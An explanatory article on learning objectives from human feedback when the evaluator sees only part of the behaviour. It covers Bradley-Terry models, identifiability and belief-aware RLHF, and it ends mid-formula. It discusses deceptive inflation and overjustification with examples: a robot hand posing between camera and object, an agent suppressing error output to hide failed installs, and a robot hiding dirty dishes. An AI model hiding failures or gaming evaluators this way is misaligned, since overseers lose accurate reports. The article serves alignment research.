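# Learning an unknown objective from human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of the behaviour

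## The problem: an unwritten objective and an evaluator who sees part of the behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on a task whose objective nobody has written down as a formula. A person watches some of what the system does and judges it, an algorithm infers from the judgements what the person wants, and the system trains towards that goal. The method assumes that people judge what really happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case where this assumption failed. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It moved between the camera and the object instead, and the people watching the video mistook this for a grasp, so their approval reinforced the pose. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

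Two problems combine in this case. The goal, a grasp, existed only in people's heads, so the algorithm had only their verdicts to learn from. Those people were judging from flat video, which shows depth poorly. Either problem alone would have been manageable. A written test for a grasp would have made the verdicts unnecessary, and a second camera would probably have made them accurate.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat the robot hand example as a case where the evaluator holds a false belief. They also distinguish a person who does not see all of the behaviour from one who sees it all but cannot assess it, such as someone who reads every line of an attempted proof and still cannot tell whether it is correct. Even a person who understood all of the behaviour might be unable to give it a numerical score, which is a good reason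 to ask an easier question, such as which of two clips is better.

Evaluators now commonly see only part of what an AI system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it retrieved. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (Digital Watch, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of how people use its programming agent. Top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Experienced users tend to approve actions automatically instead of checking each one, but they also interrupt more often when something looks odd.

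### Designer, learner and evaluator

Three parties are easy to confuse here. The *designer* builds the *learner*, an algorithm that infers an objective from feedback. The *evaluator* is the person who watches some of the learner's behaviour and gives the feedback. Sometimes the designer knows what objective the learner should find. For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the OpenAI post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hired contractors as evaluators for most of their standard test tasks and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task.

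In other settings the designer does not know the objective at all. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER, a framework in which a trainer signals approval or disapproval while an agent acts. They wanted lay users to be able to teach whatever behaviour they prefer and change their minds later, so they left the reward function out of the mathematical description of the task. The trainer alone defines what counts as optimal, and the agent cannot measure its own performance.

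Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, put TAMER on a wheeled robot named Nexi and taught it five behaviours. These included driving up to an object, stopping at the distance two people keep in conversation, and turning its back. The code was the same each time, so it could not have identified the task. The only trainer was the paper's first author, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well ordinary users would do as trainers.

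Training Nexi also exposed the evaluator's side of the problem. Nearly all the failed sessions came from mismatches between what the robot was doing and what the trainer believed it was doing. Most often, the object had moved out of range of the tracking cameras, the robot kept acting on the old position, and the trainer did not notice. The trainer could see the robot and the object clearly, but not what the robot's sensors registered. The researchers added an audible alarm.

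### A running example

A small game called Robotaxi can illustrate the definitions. It comes from *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). A bus drives on an eight-by-eight grid. Picking up a passenger is worth +6, hitting a roadblock −1, crashing into a parked car −5, and everything else 0.

A *state* is a full description of the game at one moment: the position and heading of the bus and the positions of all the objects. An *action* is the bus's choice to keep its direction, turn left or turn right. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the bus picks an action in each state. The *reward* is the number attached to a single step. The *return*, written G, is the total reward for a trajectory, and the *return function* assigns a return to each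 trajectory. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, so that G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, but for short runs γ = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Together these make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, but here the learner isn't given the rewards.

An *observation* is what the evaluator sees of a trajectory. Cui and colleagues showed people the whole map. Suppose instead that the screen shows only the left half. A bus that collects a passenger on the left (+6) and then hits a parked car on the right (−5) earns 1, but the evaluator sees only the pickup.

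In a *pairwise comparison*, the evaluator watches two trajectories, or clips from them, and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and a typical answer took three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour of one person's time. OpenAI's staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward function by hand and got a less elegant flip.

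The usual model of how people answer is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = σ(β(G(a) − G(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The number β measures how closely the evaluator's choices follow value. At β = 0 the evaluator chooses at random, and as β grows mistakes become rare. Researchers call an evaluator who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*. Suppose that in run a the bus picks up a passenger and clips a roadblock, for a return of 5, while in run b it picks up a passenger and hits a parked car, for a return of 1. With β = 0.5, the evaluator prefers a with probability σ(0.5 × 4) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and so makes a mistake about one time in eight. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) still uses this sigmoid model and averages the reward over a belief about the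 hidden state.

### What comparisons determine when the evaluator sees everything

Suppose the evaluator sees the whole map and answers as many questions as the learner asks. The question of *identifiability* is whether this unlimited feedback would determine the objective. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the reward functions that would produce identical data, since no amount of data can distinguish between them. For Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories, the paper proves that the returns assigned by any two reward functions in a group differ by a constant that is the same for every possible trajectory.

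The proof rests on the shape of the sigmoid. It always rises, so each probability belongs to exactly one difference in return, and the formula runs backwards:

G(a) − G(b) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

If the evaluator picks a over b in 88.08% of repetitions, then P / (1 − P) is 7.39, its logarithm is 2, and dividing by β = 0.5 recovers the true difference of 4. Suppose there is also a run c in which the bus touches nothing. The evaluator prefers a to c with probability σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92, which converts to a difference of 5. The learner can assign a, b and c the values 5, 1 and 0, or equally well 105, 101 and 100, and no further comparisons can show which assignment is correct.

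Adding 100 to the return of every run does not change which policy is best for the bus, because a policy's worth is its average return and every policy's average rises by 100. Lang and colleagues conclude that under full observation such comparisons completely determine the optimal policy. If β is also unknown, the learner recovers G multiplied by an unknown positive number, which does not change the best policy either.

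The rewards of individual steps remain undetermined. We can assign every state a number Φ and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward. In the return of an endless trajectory with γ below 1, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state). If all starting states have the same Φ, every return shifts by the same amount, so comparisons between returns don't change. For example, the bus might gain a point for pulling up beside a passenger and lose it on driving off. Skalse and colleagues show that the only ambiguity comes from such changes and from arbitrary rewards for steps that can never occur.

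The result holds only if the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes. A flawless evaluator always picks a over b, whether a is better by 4 or by 0.1, so the learner can infer the order of the runs but not the distances between them. The order alone isn't enough to choose between policies whose outcomes depend on chance. Let run d be a plain crash into a parked car, worth −5. A policy that always yields b is worth 1, and a policy that yields a or d with equal chance is worth 0 on average, so the first policy is better. If a were worth 20, the order of the three runs would be the same, but the second policy would be better, at 7.5 on average.

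Skalse and colleagues stress that this dependence on errors is also the weak point, because the errors must follow the assumed pattern exactly and the data must be unlimited. Measuring a probability of 0.88 with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 260 answers to the same pair. The backflip learner had 900 answers in total, so it had to generalise from clip to clip. Christiano and colleagues also found it helpful to assume that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer. If evaluators do behave like that and the learner still inverts the plain sigmoid, it estimates the difference of 4 as about 3.4, and the difference of 11 between a clean pickup and a plain crash as about 5.7, so larger differences are distorted more. The inversion applies to whatever the evaluator compared, so with half the map hidden it yields values for how runs look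 to the evaluator.

### Reactions in place of answers

People also react to machines without anyone having asked them to. They scowl at a robot vacuum or copy a chatbot's answer into a document. Cui and colleagues call the task of learning from such signals *learning from implicit human feedback* and define it by a list of eight items:

⟨S, A, T, R^H, X^H, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

S and A are the states and actions, T gives the probabilities of moving from state to state, d₀ those of the starting states, and γ is the discount factor. R^H is the reward function of the human H. X^H is the set of possible reactions. Ξ gives the probability of each reaction x, given the trajectory and R^H. The agent has to achieve the highest return under R^H, which it never sees. (Cui and colleagues call x an observation, because the agent observes it. "Reaction" avoids confusion with what the evaluator observes.)

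The definition resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent that cannot see the whole state. Cui and colleagues point out that the partially observed quantity here is the person's reward function, not the state. For example, the bus can have every parked car on its map but no information about whether the person minds a crash.

Pairwise comparison is a special case of this scheme, with "a" and "b" as the only reactions and the sigmoid as Ξ. Nobody has a formula for Ξ when the reaction is a smile, and if the learner must infer both Ξ and R^H, the same data can fit more than one pair. For example, someone who wants passengers collected and smiles when pleased produces the same recording as someone who wants them left behind and smiles when annoyed. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on facial reactions by first paying people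 in proportion to the bus's earnings, so the researchers knew what their subjects wanted while the algorithm learned to interpret their faces.

The evaluator's limited view has no symbol of its own among the eight. It can go inside Ξ, as a sum over everything the person might have seen:

Ξ(x | trajectory, R^H) = Σₒ P(o | trajectory) × P(x | o, R^H)

Mathematically this is unobjectionable, but it buries the very factor that went wrong with the robot hand.

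Newer work learns from a wider range of human reactions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used reactions decoded from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For several subjects, the agents late in training did about as well as agents that received a detailed reward signal. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models whether a user copies a chatbot's answer as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T (no longer the transition probabilities) is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore dislike it, not be disposed to act on it, or both.

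The product is hard to separate into its two factors. If 80% of users like an answer and 10% are disposed to copy, 8% will copy it, but 8% will also copy it if 10% like it and 80% are disposed to copy. Wang and colleagues estimate both factors from the text of the prompt and the response, and they prove the method unbiased if its estimated probabilities equal the true ones. That condition matters because counts of copies alone do not determine the two factors. In their experiments, they simulated the copying on datasets that already had explicit ratings, which gave them true preferences to check against.

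Researchers have taken four approaches to recovering the objective when it is unwritten and the evaluator sees only part of the behaviour. The learner can fit a return function as though the evaluator had seen everything. It can model what the evaluator believed had happened and treat the feedback as a judgement of that. It can ask the evaluator to judge only events, such as a pickup or a crash, and build the objective from those judgements. Or the designer can show the evaluator more of the behaviour and let the system ask about what it cannot infer.

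## Taking feedback at face value

The simplest approach treats each judgement as a noisy measurement of the behaviour's true value. If the evaluator prefers run a to run b, the learner counts that as evidence that a has the higher return, and it attributes contradictory answers to chance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states the underlying assumption, which is that people who disagree are giving noisy samples of one stable preference, so enough labels will average out the noise. The paper then proposes an alternative.

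The learner needs no psychology for this beyond the sigmoid. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model by minimising a single quantity:

loss = −Σ ln σ(r̂(preferred clip) − r̂(rejected clip))

Here r̂ is the total reward that the model predicts for a clip, and the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the model gave a probability of 0.88 to the clip the evaluator chose, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If the evaluator chose the other clip, it adds 2.12. Evaluators could also call two clips equally good, which counts as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. The formula has no term for what the evaluator saw, knew or believed, however many comparisons it sums.

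The method also needs little human feedback. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and most of the standard tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time. Providing five thousand labels took about five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. On some tasks, agents that learned from people did better than agents that learned from the true reward, perhaps because the human answers gave more guidance along the way.

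With language models, a prompt and an answer take the place of the trajectory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls RLHF the predominant method for aligning language models. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually first fine-tune the language model on example answers, then collect preferences between pairs of answers, fit a reward model r to those preferences by maximum likelihood, and train the language model to score well on r.

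*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model but keeps the assumption. Developers usually penalise the policy π for drifting away from the starting model π₀, with a weight λ on the penalty. The best policy then gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

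When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the last term cancels, so the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on π and π₀. Developers can therefore adjust π directly until it predicts the recorded preferences. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a natural fit for both methods when labels are treated as noisy comparisons that come from a reward, which is explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO.

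With this approach, unlimited comparisons are also guaranteed to determine the optimal policy if the evaluator sees all the behaviour and chooses according to the sigmoid. A designer who trusts those assumptions has no reason to make the learner more complicated.

### What the learner infers from a partial view

Lang and colleagues keep the sigmoid and the unlimited data and drop only the assumption that the evaluator sees everything. The AI system still sees the full state. Write s for a trajectory and O(s) for what the evaluator sees of it. Several trajectories may produce the same observation o, so the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that s is what happened given that o is what appeared. The evaluator still cares about the true return G, and therefore values an observation at the return they expect:

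V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

When the evaluator compares two runs s and s′, they prefer s with probability σ(β(V(O(s)) − V(O(s′)))). The learner doesn't know this. It assumes that the probability came from σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), inverts the sigmoid as before, and recovers a difference in V where it expected a difference in G. Up to a constant, it has learned

G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

Lang and colleagues call this the *observation return function*, G_obs. It gives each trajectory the value it appears to have. The learner then looks for a policy that maximises the average G_obs, written J_obs(π), when it should maximise the average true return, J(π). More labels don't help, because they only make the estimate of G_obs more precise. In their follow-up paper, Lang and Forré describe ordinary RLHF as using the wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs in the hope that the result will still be good.

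For example, suppose the bus on the half-hidden Robotaxi map collects a passenger on the visible left side and drives into the hidden right side. In one run it then hits a parked car, for a return of 1, and in another it hits nothing, for a return of 6. The evaluator sees the same thing both times. If they think there is a 10% chance of an unseen crash, they value both runs at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so the learner assigns 5.5 to both.

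The evaluator is wrong about both runs, in opposite directions. Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of a run as E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and the *underestimation error* as E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). The run with the crash has an overestimation error of 4.5, and the clean run has an underestimation error of 0.5. For a policy, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of these errors over the runs it produces.

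### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A policy can raise J_obs without doing anything useful, either by adding to the evaluator's overestimates or by removing underestimates. Both definitions compare the policy with a reference policy, and Lang and colleagues use a truly optimal policy as the reference.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both its average overestimation error and its J_obs are higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if both its average underestimation error and its true value J are lower than the reference policy's. In the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both with a child told by his parents to clean the house. The child shows deceptive inflation if he sweeps the dirt under the couch. He shows overjustification if he carries the broom through the living room on every trip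 so that his parents look up from the television and see it. The parents learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and they miss their programme.

Neither definition mentions intent. Emmons said that they leave out the agent's internal reasoning on purpose. A system can stumble on a behaviour by trial and error, receive better feedback and repeat it, without representing what the evaluator believes. Filan pointed out that, under such a definition, the same behaviour could count as deceptive or not depending on how badly the evaluator forms beliefs. Emmons discussed a robot that opens a refrigerator door and somehow convinces its owner that the whole house is clean. He replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when training has selected the behaviour, so opening the door matters only if it earns approval.

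The choice of reference policy is open to a similar complaint. An optimal policy might keep the evaluator better informed than any realistic system could, so another policy could count as deceptive merely for being less informative. Emmons and his coauthors considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but decided that this gave too much freedom to change what the definition meant. Emmons also doubted that their main theorem would still hold.

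### Why a policy that looks better and is worse must do one or the other

The theorem follows from one identity. For any trajectory, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

Now take a truly optimal policy π* and a policy π_obs that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. By assumption π_obs looks at least as good as π*, and it is really worse. Its J_obs is therefore no lower while its J is lower, so the gap between J_obs and J must be wider for π_obs than for π*. By the identity, that gap is Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. It can only widen if Ē⁺ rises, Ē⁻ falls, or both. Provided that π_obs also looks strictly better than π*, a rise in Ē⁺ meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the loss of true value meets the definition of overjustification. (The printed proof has one inequality the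 wrong way round, which doesn't affect the result.)

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result quantitatively in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. If a policy loses true value but still looks best, the evaluator's net error in its favour must have grown by at least the amount lost. For example, a loss of 10 units requires the error to grow by at least 10 units.

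Several conditions apply:

- The observation must be a fixed function of the state. If what the evaluator sees is partly random, the simple inversion of the sigmoid no longer yields G_obs.
- The learner must have enough comparisons to know the choice probabilities, and training must actually find a policy that maximises J_obs.
- π_obs must not be truly optimal, and π* must not already maximise J_obs.
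- The learner must be free to give each trajectory any value at all. Many learners instead add up a reward for each state, and such a sum cannot always reproduce G_obs.

Emmons told Filan that restricting a learner to state rewards might sometimes help it. The learner could infer that a run earned approval because of a good state, and then seek that state without the accompanying display.

The theorem also does not imply that partial observation always ruins training. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the policy that maximises J_obs is truly optimal even though the evaluator overestimates it. A policy can also hide something it did not cause. In another of their examples, the starting state is random, and the policy that maximises J_obs gives up reward to obscure a bad start or reveal a good one.

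Lang and colleagues conclude that DPO also ends up maximising G_obs when the preferences come from partial observations. They reach this conclusion by applying an existing theorem about inverse preference learning, a more general method that includes DPO.

### Hiding an error message

The main worked example is an agent that installs software from a command line. It first installs graphics drivers, which always succeeds and is worth +1. It may then try to install CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on graphics chips. Success is worth +10 and failure −5. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages, so a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r is the extra penalty for hiding it.

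A log that reports only the drivers has two possible explanations. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a return of −4 − r. Let p_hide be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. The evaluator's expected return for the log is then 1 − p_hide × (5 + r).

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and p_hide is 0.5. The three policies worth considering compare as follows:

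| Policy after installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy is to try CUDA and log errors. Ordinary RLHF instead selects the policy that hides errors, because it looks better to the evaluator by 1, even though it is actually worse by 0.5. Its overestimation error is therefore 1.5 higher than the best policy's, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

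The two ways of trying CUDA look different only when the installation fails. An honest log then costs 5 for certain. A silent log costs what the evaluator suspects, p_hide × (5 + r). Hiding therefore stops paying when

p_hide > 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. With r = 45 a suspicion above 10% is enough, because the thing they suspect is so much worse. A mild dislike of hidden errors is hence the awkward case: the evaluator would have to be almost certain of foul play before training favoured honesty. (At r = 0 they don't mind hidden errors at all, and the two policies are equally good.)

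Suspicion also does harm when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the success rate is below one in three, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but stopping always produces the silent log. Suppose the success rate is 10%, r = 1 and the evaluator is very suspicious, with p_hide = 0.9. Stopping is truly worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying CUDA with honest logging is worth −2.5 and the evaluator values it correctly, so it looks better than stopping. Ordinary RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator would suspect a silent log of hiding a failure. This is overjustification, and its true value is 3.5 lower than that of stopping.

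In this case, an attempt with hidden errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping, however suspicious or trusting the evaluator is. As long as success is possible, no value of p_hide leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy.

### Paying to be seen

In the companion example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The paper's formulas imply payoffs of +5 for success and −1 for failure. Default settings log only errors. A `--verbose` option also reports success, but the evaluator doesn't want to read the long output, which lowers their payoff by r. If the log reports Python and nothing more, the evaluator assigns probability p_default to NumPy having installed without a message, and the remaining probability to the agent never having tried.

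Again let installation succeed half the time and let r be 1. Once Python is installed, the default NumPy installation is truly worth 2, the verbose one 1.5, and skipping NumPy 0. An evaluator with p_default = 0.1 gives little credit for silence, so the default installation looks worth −0.25 and the verbose one 1.5. Ordinary RLHF therefore picks the verbose one, which is overjustification. With p_default = 0.9, the evaluator gives silence much more credit, and skipping NumPy looks worth 4.5 because it always produces the reassuring log with no risk of a visible error. The agent then skips the installation, and the evaluator assumes it succeeded. RLHF switches from the verbose installation to skipping NumPy at p_default = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the success rate, which gives 0.3 here.

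Neither side of that threshold gives the right answer. Default installation can never look best, because skipping NumPy produces the same log more reliably. Skipping also meets both definitions. It inflates the evaluator's estimate, and it has a lower underestimation error than default installation because it never produces the quiet success that the evaluator undervalues. Calling an agent that did nothing "overjustified" is odd, and the label fits the broom in the living room better.

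Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds in simulation. For the results they reported in detail, they computed an artificial evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories, fitted a reward to each state by logistic regression, and calculated the best policy for those rewards. They repeated largely the same procedure with different values of r and different evaluator beliefs, keeping the success rate at one half. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it matched the theory in all but four cases, where the agent chose verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would skip NumPy.

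State rewards are a likely cause of the four misses. To reproduce G_obs exactly, having Python installed would have to be worth more in a run that stops there than in a run where a NumPy failure follows, but a single reward for the state "Python installed" can't have both values. In the CUDA example, state rewards can match G_obs exactly. The simulations check the algebra well, but their evaluator follows the sigmoid and the stated beliefs by construction, so evidence about how people rate real agents has to come from experiments with language models.

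### Would a better evaluator close the gap?

A defender of the face-value approach can blame the trouble on the evaluator's mistaken beliefs, and Lang and colleagues prove that this reply is correct in one case. If the evaluator knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, then J_obs equals J. The evaluator still misjudges individual runs, but the errors cancel on average. Suppose the Robotaxi evaluator knows that the bus crashes out of sight in exactly 10% of its runs. They value every run at 5.5, which is also the true average. They overestimate one run in ten by 4.5, which balances underestimating each of the other nine by 0.5.

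The paper calls this case unrealistic, and it does little to support taking feedback at face value. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without watching anything, because they could already work out the policy's average return. Designers use RLHF because nobody can do that. The evaluator's beliefs would also have to change whenever the policy does. If the bus learns to crash every time while the evaluator still assumes it crashes 10% of the time, the evaluator will keep valuing its runs at 5.5 when they are worth 1.

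Filan raised the further difficulty that people give their ratings before training has finished, but need to know the policy that training will produce. An evaluator who thinks the agent is probably deceptive will push it towards overjustification, and one who thinks deception very unlikely will push it towards deception. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knew that the agent hides its errors would treat every silent log as a failure and so give hiding its true value of 3. Training would then switch to honest logging, which is valued at 3.5. But once the agent logs its errors, a silent log after the drivers never occurs, and the evaluator can no longer infer from the policy what such a log would mean. If the evaluator becomes less suspicious and p_hide drops below 83%, training will favour hiding again.

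Emmons suggested that evaluators might choose how suspicious to be in order to steer the training. This works for the CUDA installation that succeeds half the time, but not for the one that succeeds a tenth of the time. He also stressed that good reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, since even a perfectly rational person will give poor feedback to a robot working in a room without a camera.

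The problem doesn't depend on the sigmoid either. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow it, but they consider it an optimistic assumption and expect practice to be at least as bad. They also give an abstract example in which no pattern of answers leads to the right behaviour. A household version would be a robot that can wash the dishes and put them away, shove them dirty into a cupboard, or leave them on the table. The evaluator wants them washed and can see the table, but can't see inside the cupboard. When the robot tries to wash them, it occasionally runs out of time and leaves them out. It won't learn to wash them whichever way the evaluator ranks a clear table against a full one. If the clear table ranks higher, the robot learns to use the cupboard, which clears the table every time. If the full table ranks higher, it leaves the dishes where they are.

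## Modelling what the evaluator believes

The people who watched the robot hand wanted it to grasp the object, and they approved because they thought it had. The learner credited their approval to what the hand actually did, which was hover in front of the object. Lang and Forré propose crediting feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believes took place. If the learner models the evaluators as having mistaken hovering for grasping, it can treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good, rather than as evidence about hovering. Because the simulator records the hand's true position, training could then reward actual grasps.

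This repair needs information that the approval doesn't contain. Someone who approves of the video may want a grasp and believe they saw one, or may see that the hand is hovering and like that. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that an algorithm cannot learn both a person's values and how they choose without further assumptions. The learner therefore needs another source for its model of the evaluator's beliefs. For now, we can assume that model is perfect.

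### The belief matrix

Lang and colleagues collect the evaluator's beliefs in a table, the *belief matrix* B. It has a row for each observation o, a column for each trajectory s, and the probability B(s | o) where they meet. Every row adds up to 1. With the true returns G written as a column, the values V of all the observations come from one multiplication:

V = BG

Ordinary RLHF learns V and treats it as G, whereas a belief-aware learner looks for a G that gives the right V when multiplied by B.

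Take again the two Robotaxi runs that look alike on the half-hidden map, the clean one worth 6 and the one with an unseen crash worth 1. Add a third run, in which the bus stays on the left and touches nothing, for a return of 0. Suppose that the evaluator now thinks the first two equally likely. So

B = (½ ½ 0 ; 0 0 1), G = (6, 1, 0), V = (3.5, 0)

With β = 0.5, the evaluator prefers the pickup to the uneventful run with probability σ(1.75) ≈ 0.85. The learner inverts the sigmoid and finds a difference of 3.5. Because it has B, it can identify 3.5 as the average of two returns, but it can't determine the returns themselves. Returns of 6 and 1, 1 and 6, or −93 and 100 all fit the feedback. A learner that chose 1 and 6 would train the bus to look for parked cars on the hidden side.

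### What feedback leaves open

Two sets determine how much the learner can recover. The first contains every change to the return function that leaves the evaluator's feedback the same, because for each observation the change averages to zero over the runs the evaluator thinks possible. One such change adds 1 to the return of the clean run and subtracts 1 from the return of the crash. The second set contains every return function that the learner could build by giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along a run. The changes that belong to both sets form the *ambiguity*, and they are the only changes the learner cannot rule out.

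In symbols, the first set is the kernel of B, written ker B. The second is im Γ, the image of the operation Γ that turns state rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all the feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ and c a constant

The proof inverts the sigmoid to recover all differences between the values of observations, so BG̃ and BG can differ only by a constant c. Each row of B sums to 1, so multiplying a constant by B leaves it unchanged. Therefore B(G̃ − G − c) = 0, which means that G̃ − G − c lies in ker B. It also lies in im Γ, because G̃, G and the constant all come from state rewards. If ker B and im Γ have only zero in common, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

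Whenever the observation is a fixed function of the run and two runs look the same, ker B contains more than zero. The restriction to state rewards must then remove the remaining ambiguity, and sometimes it can. In the NumPy example of the previous section, the log looks the same whether NumPy installed quietly or the agent stopped after Python. But the agent can also do nothing, or try NumPy without Python, which visibly fails. By comparing those two runs, the learner can infer that a visible failure lowers a run's value by 1. Python followed by a visible failure is also unambiguous, so the learner can add 1 to the value of that run to get the value of Python alone. Suppose the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of 0.1 when the log is silent, and values the silent log at 0.5 more than Python alone. A quiet success must then be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 more than Python alone.

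Noise can do less harm than concealment. Lang and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth −1 and 2, in which the evaluator sees the wrong action a third of the time. An evaluator who knows this error rate, and starts out thinking both actions equally likely, values what looks like the first action at 0 and what looks like the second at 1. This difference is a third of the true one, so a learner that knows B can correct it by multiplying by three. This works even if the learner doesn't know what the evaluator saw each time.

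### Four simulated cases

In practice, this requires only a small change to the usual training loss. The learner still proposes a reward for each state and adds the rewards up into returns, but it multiplies the returns by B before comparing them with the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this on the two installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they gave to the learner. In each example, all ten training runs ended in the same policy.

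| Case | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learner | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, p_hide = 0.5 | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors | Try, log errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, p_hide = 0.9 | Try, log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.9 | Skip | Default install | Default install |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.1 | Verbose install | Default install | Default install |

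The belief-aware learner found the best action in three of four cases, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. The theorem predicts the two NumPy successes, since the ambiguity there is zero.

The failure in the first row also follows from the theorem. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, because there was no error to suppress. Both kinds of success are worth 11, but the feedback determines only their average. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, the learner can value a success with normal logging at 10 and one with suppression at 12 and still match the feedback. Normal logging then seems worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 and suppression 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.5, so the learner hides errors even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

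The return function is equally ambiguous in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The larger margin probably helped too. Stopping beats an honest attempt by 3.5 in the second row, whereas logging errors beats hiding them by only 0.5 in the first, so a much smaller misallocation of value is enough to change the decision in the first row.

A belief-aware learner can do worse than an ordinary one. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three options. Two look identical and are equally good, while the third looks different and is better. Suppose their values are 1, 1 and 2. The evaluator judges all three correctly, so ordinary RLHF picks the third. If the evaluator thinks the first two equally likely, a belief-aware learner knows only that their values average 1. It might assign them 4 and −2, and then it would pick the first. Ordinary RLHF avoids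 this mistake because it takes the evaluator's judgement of each option as its true value, which happens to be correct here. The paper leaves to future work finding learners that choose safely among the return functions that fit the feedback, or act cautiously when several fit.

The method also does not leave the evaluator better informed. In the second row, the agent correctly stops after the drivers, and the suspicious evaluator undervalues this by 5.4. A designer who judged the new policy by its approval ratings would conclude that the method had failed.

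### Small errors in B

The simulated learner had the exact B. With real people the best one can hope for is an approximation, and Lang and colleagues prove that this can be good enough. Suppose the ambiguity is zero, and the learner uses B + Δ in place of B, where the size of the error Δ is at most some sufficiently small ρ. If the learner picks the return function G̃ that comes closest to explaining the feedback, then

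‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

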